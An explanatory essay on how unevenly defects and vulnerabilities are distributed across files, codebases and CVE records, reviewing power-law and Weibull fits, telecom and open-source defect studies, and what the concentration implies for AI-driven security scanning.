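# How unevenly software vulnerabilities are distributed, and what that means for AI security scanning

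## What is a heavy-tailed distribution, and which software quantities might follow one?

A defect, or bug, is a mistake in code that can make a program behave wrongly. Most defects are a nuisance, such as a button that does nothing or a total that comes out wrong. A vulnerability is a defect that an attacker could use to breach security, for instance to read someone else's files or take over the machine. Both are unevenly distributed across software, and a few files, projects or individual flaws may account for much of the trouble. The degree of concentration matters in practice now that language models can search code for vulnerabilities. If most of the danger is in a few places, a modest amount of searching could remove most of it. The same effort would achieve much less if the danger is spread thinly, or if the remaining flaws are much harder to find than the ones already fixed.

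A disclosed vulnerability usually gets a CVE record, a numbered entry in the public Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures catalogue. These records cover only vulnerabilities that people have found and reported, so a project may have many records simply because many people have searched it. Many records also include a severity score, most often on a scale from 0 to 10, which rates how bad an attack could be rather than the damage anyone has suffered. The score is based on factors such as whether the attacker needs a password and how much control a successful attack would give.

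AI scanning means using language models to look for vulnerabilities. The model usually works as an agent with tools to read files, run the program and try inputs that might break it. A harness, which is ordinary software around the model, divides up the code, runs tests and checks the model's findings before a person looks at them.

### Heavy tails and the power law

Some quantities, such as human height, have a typical size. Newman's *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* notes that the tallest adult man on record was 4.8 times as tall as the shortest. The largest American city, by contrast, has at least 150,000 times the population of the smallest town. Statisticians describe this difference by how fast the chance of exceeding a value x shrinks as x grows in the tail of the distribution, the part that covers the largest values.

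A heavy-tailed distribution is one whose tail falls more slowly than that of any exponential distribution. If defects per file followed an exponential distribution and half of all files had more than 5 defects, a quarter would have more than 10, an eighth more than 15, and about one in a million more than 100. *Rare-event Probability Estimation via Empirical Likelihood Maximization* (2013) defines a heavy tail formally as one where the chance of exceeding x, multiplied by e^(tx), grows without limit as x increases, for every positive t.

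A quantity with an upper limit therefore cannot have a heavy tail in the strict sense. Severity scores stop at 10, so they are light-tailed, though the damage from the flaws they describe may be heavy-tailed. The number of defects in a file is also limited, by the file's length, but that limit is far above most counts, so a heavy-tailed curve can still approximate the counts below it well.

The best-known heavy-tailed curve is the power law, or Pareto distribution, after the Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto. Above some minimum value x_min, the chance of exceeding x is

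(x_min / x)^α

where α is a positive constant. Doubling x always divides the chance by 2^α, wherever one starts. With α = 2 and the same median of 5 defects per file, about one file in 800 would have more than 100 defects, against one in a million under the exponential.

The same formula fixes how much of the total the largest items hold. The items bigger than x make up a fraction p = (x_min/x)^α of all items. Adding up their sizes and dividing by the grand total gives (x_min/x)^(α−1). Eliminating x between the two expressions leaves the share held by the top fraction p:

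share = p^((α−1)/α), for α above 1.

For the top fifth, p = 0.2. If α = 1.16, the exponent is 0.16/1.16, or about 0.138, and 0.2 raised to that power is about 0.80, which gives the familiar 80/20 rule. If α = 2, the exponent is 0.5 and the top fifth holds only about 45%. Wagner (2025), in *On the Statistical Physics of Wealth Distribution*, solves for the α at which a top fraction f holds 1 − f of the total: α = log f / log(f/(1−f)). The 80/20 rule therefore holds for only one value of α, about 1.16.

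When α is 1 or less, the share formula no longer applies because the distribution's mean is infinite. Any real set of files has a finite average, but Newman explains that this average never settles, because a new sample may contain one item large enough to pull its average far above the previous sample's. The share held by the top 1%, or by any other fixed fraction, also gradually approaches 100% as the sample grows. If vulnerabilities per codebase followed such a distribution, the average over a hundred projects would be almost useless for predicting the total in the next hundred.

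Papers differ in which exponent they quote. Newman and many others quote the exponent of the probability density, which is α + 1, so a power law with exponent 2.5 in their convention has α = 1.5.

### Why an 80/20 split does not prove a power law

The lognormal and Weibull distributions are serious alternatives to the power law. A quantity is lognormal if its logarithm follows the bell curve. The Weibull distribution raises the quantity to a power k, called the shape, inside the exponential. It is heavy-tailed only when k is below 1, and at k = 1 it is the exponential distribution. *Estimation of heavy tails in optical non-linear processes* (2020) notes that both distributions can have heavy tails even though the averages of the quantity, its square and all higher powers are finite. The table compares them with the exponential and two power laws. Φ stands for the cumulative bell curve.

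| Distribution | Chance of exceeding x | Tail | Held by top 20% | Held by top 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, mean m | e^(−x/m) | Light | 52% | 6% |
| Weibull, k = 0.5 | e^(−(x/λ)^k) | Heavy | 78% | 16% |
| Lognormal, σ = 1.68 | 1 − Φ((ln x − μ)/σ) | Heavy | 80% | 26% |
| Power law, α = 2 | (x_min/x)^α | Heavy | 45% | 10% |
| Power law, α = 1.16 | (x_min/x)^α | Heavy | 80% | 53% |

The exponential row uses the curve in *Evidence for the exponential distribution of income in the USA*, which gives the top fraction p a share of p(1 − ln p). The top 20% hold a larger share under this light-tailed distribution than under a power law with α = 2, though the order reverses closer to the top. The Weibull, the lognormal and the power law with α = 1.16 all give the top 20% roughly 80% of the total, but the share held by the top 1% ranges from 16% to 53%. That difference would matter a great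 deal to a team that can examine only one file in a hundred, and the team could not tell from an 80/20 figure which curve it faced.

In *Formalization of the generalized Pareto principle and structural typicality of the 20/80-rule*, Hippeläinen (2026) similarly finds that splits near 80/20 can occur without a heavy tail. He treats a curve as a profile of output across a bounded range of inputs, rather than as a ranking of items by size, and calculates the fraction p for which the most productive p of inputs yields 1 − p of the output. For ranges typical of datasets with 100 to 100,000 points, p is between about 0.15 and 0.26 for exponential profiles and between 0.20 and 0.29 for bell curves.

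A power law forms a straight line on a plot with logarithmic scales on both axes, and researchers used to identify power laws this way, but other distributions can look roughly straight too. Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007), in *Power-law distributions in empirical data*, drew 100 values each from a power law, a lognormal and an exponential, and all three plots looked more or less straight. Fitting a line by regression also gives bad estimates of the exponent. On artificial data with a known density exponent of 2.5, lines fitted to the histogram gave estimates between about 1.2 and 1.5.

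Their replacement, now a common test, starts by fitting the tail. Real data rarely follow a power law down to the smallest values, so the analyst tries each possible x_min. For each one, the analyst estimates α from the n values above it, as n divided by the sum of ln(x/x_min), and measures the largest gap between the fitted cumulative curve and the real one. The analyst then keeps the x_min for which this gap is smallest.

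The best-fitting power law can still describe the data poorly. To test it, the analyst generates artificial datasets from the fitted model (about 2,500, for accuracy to two decimal places), refits the model to each one, and counts how often an artificial dataset lies further from its own fit than the real data lie from theirs. If that happens in a tenth of cases or fewer, Clauset and colleagues rule the power law out. Otherwise, the last step is to compare the power law with other distributions, checking which makes the observed data more probable and whether the difference is larger than chance would produce.

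This procedure rarely gives a clear answer. Clauset and colleagues applied it to 24 quantities that people had conjectured to follow power laws, from earthquakes to book sales. Seventeen were consistent with a power law, but the evidence was truly convincing only for the frequency of words in English text. A lognormal distribution remained possible for all but one of the 24. With 100 observations or fewer, the goodness-of-fit test could not rule out a power law even for data drawn from an exponential distribution.

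### What this means for software data

The best-documented candidates for heavy tails in software are the numbers of links between its parts. Louridas, Spinellis and Vlachos (2008), in *Power Laws in Software*, counted dependencies among Java classes, Perl packages, operating-system libraries and other modules. For Eclipse, a large programming tool written in Java, the number of other classes that use a given class had a density exponent of 2.02, which means an α of about 1, the point at which the mean stops being finite. The number of classes that a given class itself uses had a much thinner tail, with α a little above 2. But Louridas and colleagues judged these fits by r², the share of variance that a straight line accounts for, and Clauset and colleagues show that r² can be high even when the data do not follow a power law. The link counts are therefore clearly skewed, but the exact form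 of their distribution is much less certain.

Defects per file are closer to the question here. Murgia, Concas and colleagues (2009), in *An Analysis of Bug Distribution in Object Oriented Systems*, matched bug-tracker IDs to code changes in Eclipse and in NetBeans, a similar tool, and inferred a power-law tail from logarithmic plots, with α between 1.5 and 2.5. They present the 80/20 rule as a consequence of such a tail when α is small enough, but their own values are too large. Under the share formula, those values give the top fifth of files only 38% to 58% of the defects. Real code might still show an 80/20 split, because the many files with few or no defects lie below the tail and add to the concentration, but then the power law would not be the reason.

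There are other reasons to be cautious about these data. Murgia and colleagues counted any tracked issue, which could include a request for a new feature. They also found that a single issue sometimes led to changes in tens or even hundreds of files, so the counts for different files are not independent, although the standard test assumes they are. They cite earlier work by Zhang in which a Weibull curve fitted defects across Eclipse packages better than a power law. They take this as support for a power law because the two tails often look alike, but that similarity supports a Weibull equally well.

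Every count of bugs is also a partial sample, since it leaves out undiscovered ones. Sormunen, Leskelä and Saramäki (2024), in *Distinguishing subsampled power laws from other heavy-tailed distributions*, simulated a similar kind of sampling. In software terms, it is as if each file had some true number of defects and searchers found each defect with the same fixed probability. Estimates of a power law's exponent remained fairly accurate under this sampling, but the type of distribution was harder to identify, and the Clauset test wrongly rejected the power law for a large fraction of samples that came from one. The problem is probably worse for real bug data, because some defects are far easier to find than others and some files get far more attention.

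For most decisions about scanning, then, it makes sense to measure concentration directly, by ranking the files or projects and adding up the vulnerabilities in the top ones, without settling which distribution they follow. *Statistical Laws in Complex Systems* (2024) gives a general reason: figures computed from an assumed law can fit the data much less well than the law itself seems to. The choice of distribution matters mainly for predicting a worst case larger than any seen so far, because distributions that are indistinguishable over the observed range can give very different predictions beyond it.

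### Four distributions that are easy to confuse

"Bugs follow a power law" could refer to at least four quantities: the number of defects in each file, the number of vulnerabilities in each codebase, the ease of finding each flaw, or the harm each flaw causes. The ease of finding a flaw is its detection rate, the chance per unit of search that a given method finds it.

Suppose there are five codebases with ten files each. Every file has two defects, which makes 100 in all. One defect in five is a vulnerability, so there are 20 vulnerabilities, four in each codebase. One pass of a scanner has a 10% chance of finding any given vulnerability, and each vulnerability would cause $10,000 of damage if attackers used it. Nothing is skewed so far, and we can now change one thing at a time while keeping the rest the same.

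| Quantity | The one change | Resulting skew | Decision it bears on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defects per file | In each codebase, two files have eight defects each, four have one and four have none | 20% of files hold 80% of defects | Which files to examine first |
| Vulnerabilities per codebase | One codebase has 16 vulnerabilities among its 20 defects; the other four have one each | 20% of codebases hold 80% of vulnerabilities | Which projects to scan |
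| Detection rate per flaw | Four vulnerabilities have a 40% chance of discovery per pass; the other 16 have 2.5% | 20% of vulnerabilities supply 80% of expected finds on the first pass | How long to keep scanning, and when to change method |
| Harm per flaw | Four vulnerabilities would cause $40,000 of damage each; the other 16 would cause $2,500 | 20% of vulnerabilities account for 80% of possible damage | What to repair first |

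In each row, one quantity has an 80/20 split while the other three are perfectly even. So finding most of a program's defects in a fifth of its files does not by itself show whether a few projects hold most of the vulnerabilities, or whether a few vulnerabilities cause most of the damage.

Skewed detection rates are the most likely to mislead anyone who tracks the number of bugs found. In the example, the first pass should find two vulnerabilities whether or not the rates are equal. After ten independent passes, the scanner would have found about 13 of the 20 if the rates were equal, but fewer than 8 if they were skewed. By then, the scanner with skewed rates would find only about one new vulnerability every three passes, even though most were still in the code. Reliability growth models forecast future finds from past ones, and their forecasts depend heavily on the assumptions made about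 these rates.

In real software, the four quantities are probably correlated to some degree. One flaw in a library that thousands of programs depend on can cause widespread harm. Such a library also attracts more people looking for flaws, which raises its count of CVE records even if its code is no worse than average.

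## Are defects concentrated in a few files?

In nearly every system researchers have measured, a minority of files contain most of the defects. The 20% of files with the most defects usually contain at least 60% of the total, though not always the 80% of the popular 80/20 rule. But these files are often long, so covering most of the defects usually means reading much more than 20% of the code. There is also much less evidence about vulnerabilities than about defects in general.

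### What the main studies counted

The best-known measurements come from telephone equipment. *Quantitative analysis of faults and failures in a complex software system* (Fenton and Ohlsson, 2000) sampled 140 modules (units of code that developers manage as one piece) from one release of an Ericsson switching system and 246 from the next. *A replicated quantitative analysis of fault distributions in complex software systems* (Andersson and Runeson, 2007) repeated the analysis on three telecommunications projects. *A Second Replicated Quantitative Analysis of Fault Distributions in Complex Software Systems* (Galinac Grbac, Runeson and Huljenić, 2013) repeated it on five consecutive releases of a mobile switching product and compared the results of all three studies. In the last column below, "later defects" are those found in tests at the installation site or, in the first two studies, in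 actual use.

| Study | Modules in each release or project | Testing defects in the worst 20% of modules | Share of code in those modules | Later defects in the worst 10% of modules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fenton and Ohlsson | 140 and 246 | 60% | 30% | 100% and 80% |
| Andersson and Runeson | 45 to 90 | 63–70% | 25–39% | 59–74% |
| Galinac Grbac and colleagues | 71 to 302 | 63–80% | 23–32% | 39–62% |

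These percentages depend heavily on which modules are ranked. Galinac Grbac and colleagues included only new or modified modules with at least one reported defect. Including modules with no reported defects would have made defects look more concentrated.

*"Tail Splitting" to Predict Failing Software Modules* (Chillarege and Santhanam, 2006) covers more than 13,000 modules of an IBM operating system, of which 1,565 had at least one severe defect. About 2% of all modules held 44% of the severe defects, and about 12% held all of them. The concentration looks weak if only the 1,565 modules with severe defects are counted, because the modules that held 44% of the defects make up 17.6% of that smaller group.

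How concentrated defects are also depends on how many there are. In *Using Static Analysis to Determine Where to Focus Dynamic Testing Effort*, Ostrand, Weyuker and Bell followed an AT&T inventory system through twelve releases over three years. In the first release, the worst 10% of files held 68% of the defects. The share of files with any defect fell from 40% in the first release to 7% in the last, and the researchers concluded that defects became more concentrated as the system matured.

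Much of that change arises because the last release had far fewer defects (273) than files (1,740). Even if no file had more than one defect, only 16% of the files would have had any. A fairer test compares the number of files that had defects with the number expected if the same defects had landed at random, with every file equally likely to be hit.

| Release | Files | Defects | Files with a defect | Files expected by chance |
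|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 584 | 990 | 233 | 477 |
| 8 | 1,197 | 490 | 148 | 402 |
| 12 | 1,740 | 273 | 120 | 253 |

Defects in this system were clustered, affecting at most about half as many files as they would have if they were spread at random. But by this measure, the clustering was about as strong in release 12 as in release 1. The fall from 40% to 7% came mostly from having fewer defects and three times as many files.

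The same caution applies to open-source software. In *The vital few and trivial many*, Illes-Seifert and Paech (2009) studied nine projects, most written in Java, and counted defects by searching the developers' notes on each change. The share of files containing 80% of defects ranged from 1.3% to 27.2% across projects. In 30 of the 45 releases, all known defects were in fewer than a quarter of the files, though some of those releases may have had few known defects.

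In *Are 20% of Files Responsible for 80% of Defects?*, Walkinshaw and Minku (2018) studied the broadest sample, 100 popular, active projects from the code-hosting site GitHub. They looked for changes whose descriptions contained the terms "bug" and "fix", and checked 500 of them by hand. On average, the worst 20% of files accounted for 80.5% of the fixes, almost exactly what the 80/20 rule predicts. They counted a fix that touched five files as five defects, as Ostrand and colleagues did.

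### Do files that fail in testing also fail in use?

A tester's list of bad modules is useful to a scanner only if those modules still contain undiscovered defects, since defects caught before release do not harm users. In the two releases Fenton and Ohlsson studied, 93% and 77% of the defects found before release were in modules that had no later defects, which suggests that the modules on such a list might have none left. *What you can and cannot do with the basic metrics*, a 1999 summary of the work, offers the explanation that a high count before release is more likely to indicate thorough testing than bad code.

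Both replications found the opposite. Modules with no later defects contained 13% to 36% of the early defects in Andersson and Runeson's three projects, and 2% to 26% in the five releases that Galinac Grbac and colleagues studied. The results differ partly because the studies define "later" differently. Fenton and Ohlsson counted defects from site tests and the first year of operation, while Andersson and Runeson counted those from site tests and the first months of operation. Galinac Grbac and colleagues had no data from operation, so their result shows only that the same modules kept failing different tests.

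The IBM data include failures in real use, and they support the replications. Chillarege and Santhanam divided testing into three phases and tracked failures at customers' sites for 30 months. Nineteen modules had severe defects in all three phases, and 63% of those failed in the field within six months, compared with between 8% and 28% of modules with severe defects in only one phase. Nineteen modules is a small group, but the pattern makes sense. A high defect count from one round of testing may reflect how hard the testers looked, whereas a module that fails several kinds of test probably has something wrong with it. The module with the most defects, 21, was not among the nineteen.

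Defects found in use often look extremely concentrated, but small numbers are again a problem. Illes-Seifert and Paech report that an earlier study of the AT&T system found its post-release defects in less than 1% of the files. Ostrand and colleagues report that only 2% of roughly 5,000 defects were found in the field, or about eight per release. A typical release had around 1,000 files, so eight defects could not have touched much more than 1% of them however they were spread.

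### Which curve fits?

The power law and the Weibull distribution that researchers have proposed for Eclipse look like rivals, but they describe different curves. Murgia and colleagues plotted the share of files with more than x bugs. Zhang, Tan and Marchesi (2009), in *The Distribution of Program Sizes and Its Implications*, lined up the files from longest to shortest and plotted the share of all defects that lay in the first fraction p of them. They fitted this second curve with the Weibull formula

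share = 1 − e^(−(p/γ)^β)

where γ and β are constants. For defects reported in the six months before the release of Eclipse 3.0, γ was 0.193 and β was 0.78. Setting p to 0.2 gives 64%, close to the 62% of defects that were really in the longest fifth of files. The formula is only an approximation, since for p = 1, meaning every file, it gives 97% of the defects rather than 100%.

So the Weibull formula here describes positions in a ranking. It does not give the chance that a file has more than x bugs. In an earlier study, Zhang had fitted the same kind of curve with modules ranked by their number of defects, and in that case the formula actually implies a power law among the very worst modules. When p is small, 1 − e^(−(p/γ)^β) is almost equal to (p/γ)^β, so the share grows in proportion to p^β. For a power law the exponent is (α−1)/α, and matching the two gives

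α = 1/(1 − β), for β below 1.

If β were 0.6, for example, α would be 2.5, at the upper end of the range Murgia and colleagues found for bugs per file. A Weibull fit to the ranking and a power-law tail in the counts can therefore both describe the same software accurately. They differ further down the ranking, among files with middling numbers of bugs, but a power law fitted only to the tail makes no prediction for those files.

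Concas, Marchesi and colleagues (2011), in *On the Distribution of Bugs in the Eclipse System*, found that the lognormal and two other skewed distributions fit the bug data from five versions of Eclipse at least as well as the Weibull did. Walkinshaw and Minku applied the test of Clauset and colleagues to their 100 GitHub projects and could rule out a power law in 34 of them. The other 66 passed, but small samples can easily pass without following a power law, and Walkinshaw and Minku did not report whether another curve would have fit those projects better. The 80/20 split was much more consistent than the shape of the underlying distribution.

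### Are the worst files just the longest ones?

If every line of code were equally likely to contain a mistake, long files would have more defects because they have more lines. Defects would then be concentrated in a few files even though no file was badly written. A scanner that has to read every line would gain nothing from choosing one file over another.

Derek Jones, who writes a blog on software engineering data, worked through this possibility in 2025. Shape of Code's *Percentage of methods containing no reported faults* deals with methods, the named blocks of code that make up a Java file. It assumes that mistakes are scattered evenly over the lines and that each mistake lies within a single method. The reasoning then goes in four steps:

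1. Method lengths follow a power law. In Java, the number of methods with L lines falls roughly as L^(−2.35), so α is 1.35.
2. If the program has T lines in all, the chance that the next reported defect lies in a particular method of length L is L/T.
3. The chance that this method has escaped every one of F reported defects is (1 − L/T)^F, or approximately e^(−FL/T).
4. Adding up this chance over all the methods gives the expected number that have never needed a fix.

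In a program with 1,000 methods and 1,000 reported defects, more than half of the methods would have no reported defects under this calculation. If all the methods were the same length, only about 37% would have none.

The longest fifth of methods contain about 66% of the lines, by the share formula for a power law (0.2^(0.35/1.35) ≈ 0.66). Since mistakes are spread evenly over lines, those methods also contain about 66% of the mistakes, and the longest 1% of methods contain about 30%. That is as much concentration as most of the telephone studies found, and it comes entirely from differences in length.

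Jones also tries a second version, in which each mistake found in a method makes the next report more likely to involve that method. More methods then have no reported mistakes, because the reports are concentrated in fewer of them. He knew of no dataset with the counts needed to test either version. He thinks the 80/20 pattern arises instead because 20% of the code runs 80% of the time. If he is right, rarely used code may contain just as many mistakes per line as heavily used code, but fewer people run into them. That would matter for security, since an attacker can deliberately trigger code that ordinary users almost never run.

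Length does not explain the telephone results, however. In Fenton and Ohlsson's system, the worst 20% of modules had 60% of the testing defects but 30% of the code, which is 3.5 times as many defects per line as in the other modules. In the eight datasets from the two replications, this ratio ranges from 2.8 to about 13. These ratios are slightly inflated because some modules rank worst partly by chance, but the average module had a dozen or more defects, so chance cannot explain most of the gap.

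In open-source projects, file length seems to matter more. Illes-Seifert and Paech found that in most releases, the files with 80% of the defects held 30% to 60% of the code. In one release of Ant, a tool for building Java programs, they held 89%, so those files had fewer defects per line than the rest. Only about five releases had 80% of their defects in less than a quarter of the code, and often the same project's next release did not.

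The evidence from Eclipse is similar. Zhang and colleagues found that the lengths of its files follow a lognormal distribution, and under their fitted curves the longest fifth of files would contain about 70% of the lines. Those files had only 53% to 62% of the defects, which means they had roughly half to three-quarters as many defects per line as the others. The AT&T system showed a small difference in the other direction. When Ostrand and colleagues grouped its files by size, the largest files had about 20% more defects per line than the smallest.

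Long files therefore tend to have more defects in total, but length is a poor guide to defects per line. A correlation between the two can also be misleading. Even if the number of defects had nothing to do with length, dividing it by length would give long files fewer defects per line. Galinac Grbac and colleagues attribute this objection to Khaled El Emam and his co-authors, and for that reason treat their own correlations with caution, though these were weak in any case.

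Other features of a file predict its defects per line better. In the AT&T system, new files and recently changed files generally had substantially more defects per line than old, unchanged ones. Defects per line also varied by file type. New makefiles, which contain instructions for building the program, had 23 defects per thousand lines, compared with 3.4 for Java and 0.8 for XML. In *Predicting Fault Incidence Using Software Change History*, Graves, Karr and colleagues likewise found that a module's history of changes was generally more useful for predicting defects than measurements of its code.

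It is less clear how much combining such features improves on ranking files by length alone. Ostrand and colleagues combined them in a statistical model that predicted the number of defects in each file of the next release. The 20% of files it ranked highest contained between 71% and 85% of the defects. But according to Zhang and colleagues, later work by Ostrand's group found that the longest 20% of files in an inventory system contained 73% of its defects.

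### Are vulnerable files any easier to pick out?

Vulnerabilities are a small minority of defects, and they may not be in the same files as the rest. *Predicting Vulnerable Software Components* (Neuhaus, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2007) traced the security fixes in the code of Mozilla, the family of programs that includes the Firefox browser. Only about 4% of more than 10,000 components had ever needed a security fix. That percentage alone is weak evidence that vulnerabilities are concentrated, because only a few hundred were known and most components were bound to have none.

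They also found, more surprisingly, that a component with one past vulnerability was generally not likely to have another. Security flaws may therefore not behave like the defects in the telephone studies, where the same modules kept failing. Vulnerable components did resemble each other in the code they imported and the functions they called. A model based on these similarities found about half of the vulnerable components (its recall), and about two-thirds of the components it flagged were vulnerable (its precision).

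*Evaluating Complexity, Code Churn, and Developer Activity Metrics as Indicators of Software Vulnerabilities* (Shin, Meneely and colleagues, 2011) studied Firefox and the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. It used models to predict which files were vulnerable, based on how complicated each file was, how much it had changed and who had worked on it. The models found more than 80% of the known vulnerable files and wrongly flagged fewer than 25% of the others.

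Those rates sound better than they are, because so few files are vulnerable. If 3 files in every 100 are vulnerable, a model that catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 25% of the rest will flag about 27 files, of which only two or three are vulnerable, a precision of about 9%. Shin and colleagues' models also largely picked out long files. They calculated that, compared with choosing files at random, the models would have cut the number of files to inspect by over 71%, but the number of lines by only a little over 28%.

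Vulnerabilities in Windows Vista were even harder to predict. *Searching for a Needle in a Haystack* (Zimmermann, Nagappan and Williams, 2010) tested measures of complexity, change, test coverage and the structure of the teams that wrote the code. Most of the parts these measures flagged were vulnerable (high precision), but they missed most of the vulnerable parts (low recall). Using the dependencies between parts of the system instead raised recall substantially but lowered precision.

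None of these studies could score a model on vulnerabilities that nobody had found yet. If a model flagged a file with no recorded vulnerabilities, the file may have been clean, or it may have contained a flaw that researchers had missed, so precision could be higher than it appears. But if researchers had mostly searched certain kinds of file, a model could score well just by learning where they had looked. An AI scan that searched flagged and unflagged files with equal effort would help to separate these possibilities.

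### Is it a mistake to target the worst 20%?

Walkinshaw and Minku found an 80/20 split but argued against using it. Their first objection is that the worst files are hard to identify in advance. Ranking files by how often developers had changed them typically identified between 50% and 75% of the 20% of files with the most fixes, and ranking by length identified less than half.

They also argue that focusing on those files would probably be misguided even with a perfect list. Most fixes involved several files. When a fix touched one of the most-fixed files, typically fewer than half of the files involved were in the worst 20%, and developers rarely had to fix the others. Counting every file that these fixes touched, 80% of bug fixes involved 32% of the files in the median project, and 47% or more in a quarter of projects.

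Walkinshaw and Minku suspect that many of the most-fixed files are not especially defective. Some files are hubs that much of the program depends on. When a developer corrects a mistake elsewhere, perhaps by changing a data format, the hub often has to change too, so its count of fixes goes up even though the mistake was in another file.

The best reply is that finding a flaw takes less work than fixing it. A scanner only needs to start with one file that reveals the problem, and can then follow the connections to the other files that the repair will touch. On this view, the 32% figure measures the work of repair and overstates the work of discovery.

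The reply fails if the hub theory is right, because the scanner would then start in files that were changed only to accommodate mistakes made elsewhere. Some evidence counts against the strongest version of that theory. Ostrand and colleagues counted a change as a defect fix only if it touched one or two files, which excludes the sweeping changes that would inflate a hub's count the most. The defects they counted were still highly concentrated, with 68% of those in the first release found in the worst tenth of files. But a two-file fix can still consist of one real correction and one adaptation, and they checked their rule for recognising fixes only informally, on a small sample.

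Walkinshaw and Minku proposed a direct test: take a hand-checked collection of bugs, separate the essential correction in each fix from the adaptations around it, and see whether the corrections are mostly in the most-fixed files. For security scanning, the test would have to use vulnerabilities, because the Mozilla results give a reason to doubt that vulnerabilities recur in the same places as ordinary defects.

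## Are vulnerabilities concentrated in a few codebases?

A few vendors and packages account for a large share of CVE records, but people have also searched those products the most, and many of them are very large. When researchers run the same tool on thousands of projects, the findings still cluster in a minority of them, but how strongly they cluster varies widely between studies. Nobody appears to have published how much the number of findings per line of code varies between codebases in AI scans.

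### How are CVE records spread?

The US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD) adds details such as severity to CVE records. *Cleaning the NVD* (2020) corrected mislabelled vendor names in the database and then ranked the vendors. The ten with the most records accounted for about 36% of all records. The ten with the most affected products accounted for 22% of all products, and only four vendors were on both lists, which suggests that the number of products alone doesn't explain why the leading vendors have so many records. Those vendors may still have more records because their products are larger (an operating system and a small plug-in each count as one product) or because more researchers examine them.

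Vulnerabilities are even more unevenly distributed across open-source packages. *Tracking Down Software Cluster Bombs* (2025) examined the security database of Debian, a version of Linux that comes with thousands of separate packages. The median of the 3,527 packages in the database had two entries. The four packages with the most entries were the Linux kernel (3,025), the browsers Chromium (1,571) and Firefox (1,347), and the code-hosting program GitLab (981). Together, these four had 6,924 entries, while the bottom half of packages had at most about 3,500.

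*M-STAR* (2018) is a rare attempt to identify the shape of the vulnerability distribution across codebases. It plotted vulnerabilities per Debian package for 2001 to 2016 on logarithmic axes, found a straight line, and attributed the pattern to a power law. Clauset and colleagues showed that such a line is weak evidence for a power law, so the Debian data establish that the distribution is very skewed but don't identify its exact shape.

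CVE records can also be grouped by who issues them. Hundreds of organisations can issue them, including software makers, security firms and GitHub. The total more than doubled in 2026, and Lbath, Suri and colleagues found in *SoK* (2026) that six issuers accounted for about two-thirds of the increase: GitHub, the security company VulnCheck, Oracle, the Linux kernel, Chrome and Microsoft.

The six issuers cover more than six codebases, because GitHub issues records for many unrelated projects, although Chrome's records mostly concern one browser. The rise was fairly broad, with about two-thirds of the largest issuers publishing more records than before. Vendors and projects published 2.8 times as many records about their own software as a year earlier, whereas that number had not grown more than 1.3-fold in any year between 2019 and 2025. Third parties, such as researchers and bug bounty programmes,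 published only 1.6 times as many as a year earlier. Lbath and colleagues suggest that code owners have gained the most from AI discovery so far.

Some of the increase may have little to do with new discoveries. APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) summarises a mid-year forecast from FIRST, an association of security response teams. The forecasters cite issuers clearing their backlogs as well as AI. A vendor that publishes a year of delayed records in one month will rise in the rankings even if its code and search effort have not changed.

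### What does a high count measure?

Whether a flaw gets its own CVE record depends partly on counting rules. *Vulnerability Abundance* (Leverett and van der Ham-de Vos, 2026) summarises the main ones: developers must be able to fix the flaw independently of other flaws, it must affect an identifiable codebase, and the same type of bug in two products gets two records. OpenSSL and LibreSSL, two encryption libraries, routinely receive separate records for bugs with the same structure. One mistake can therefore add to the counts of several projects that share code.

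Many real flaws never get a CVE record. Anthropic (2026) publishes a dashboard of the vulnerabilities its Claude models have found in open-source software. By November 2, maintainers had patched 629 of them, but the findings as a whole, patched or not, had received only 230 CVE records. Anthropic lets maintainers decide whether to publish an advisory, and some release the fix without one.

Differences in search effort can distort the counts even more. Suppose projects A and B each have 100,000 lines of code and 100 vulnerabilities, and each search pass has a 10% chance of finding any given vulnerability. After s passes, the expected number found is 100 × (1 − 0.9^s). The table starts with equal effort and adds one difference at a time, keeping the earlier ones.

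| Difference added | Records for A | Records for B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None: one pass over each project | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| Searchers make ten passes over A | 65 | 10 | 6.5 |
| B's maintainers request records for only half of the finds | 65 | 5 | 13 |
| A has ten times as much code and ten times as many vulnerabilities | 651 | 5 | 130 |

Both projects have one vulnerability per thousand lines in every row, but in the last row A has 130 times as many recorded vulnerabilities as B. The second row is the most misleading for anyone choosing what to scan, because A has 6.5 times as many records as B but only 35 undiscovered vulnerabilities to B's 90. Another pass would find about nine in B and three or four in A.

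Ten times the effort found only 6.5 times as many vulnerabilities in A because later passes had fewer left to find. If each pass had a 0.1% chance of finding a given flaw, the ratio would be almost exactly ten. Counts of hard-to-find flaws are therefore the most sensitive to differences in effort.

Correcting for this would require a measure of effort, and CVE records contain little that could serve as one. Lbath and colleagues found that the number of people and organisations credited with finding vulnerabilities rose from 3,987 in the first ten months of 2025 to 10,326 a year later. But only 43% of the 2026 records name a finder, and the credits don't record how long the search took. The records also omit people who searched and found nothing.

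### Is AI scanning reaching software that nobody had examined?

Lalit Maganti maintains the trace processor in Perfetto, a tool for analysing recordings of how programs run. Maganti (2026) argues in *17 bugs in 10 weeks from AI security scanning* that security researchers used to concentrate on the highest-stakes targets, such as operating-system kernels, encryption libraries and password managers. Much other code had some relevance to security but drew little attention, and AI can now scan it.

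His main evidence is his own project. In early April 2026, a central team that appears to scan projects across Google with AI began sending him reports. He eventually received 21, of which 17 described real problems. Ten were missing checks on the size or position of data in memory, and five involved using memory after the program had released it. Google had already tested this code with fuzzers, which feed a program huge numbers of altered inputs to see whether it fails. The fuzzers had found most of the easy bugs, and many of the remaining ones needed a very precise sequence of bytes to trigger them. But his team and security experts had rarely had time to review the code by hand.

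How much a project will notice depends, on Maganti's account, on whether it handles untrusted input (data that an attacker could have prepared) and on how closely people have already examined it:

- Security-critical programs that read untrusted input, such as the Linux kernel, OpenSSL and the download tool curl, will get many complex reports and more false alarms, because researchers have already found much of what was easy. Their rarely used parts, such as old drivers, may be closer to unexamined code.
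- Programs that read untrusted input but have had no audit, like his own, will get a wave of simple bugs at a manageable pace. He expects AI scanning to have the most impact here.
- Programs that handle only trusted data, such as internal tools and mathematical libraries, will probably notice nothing.

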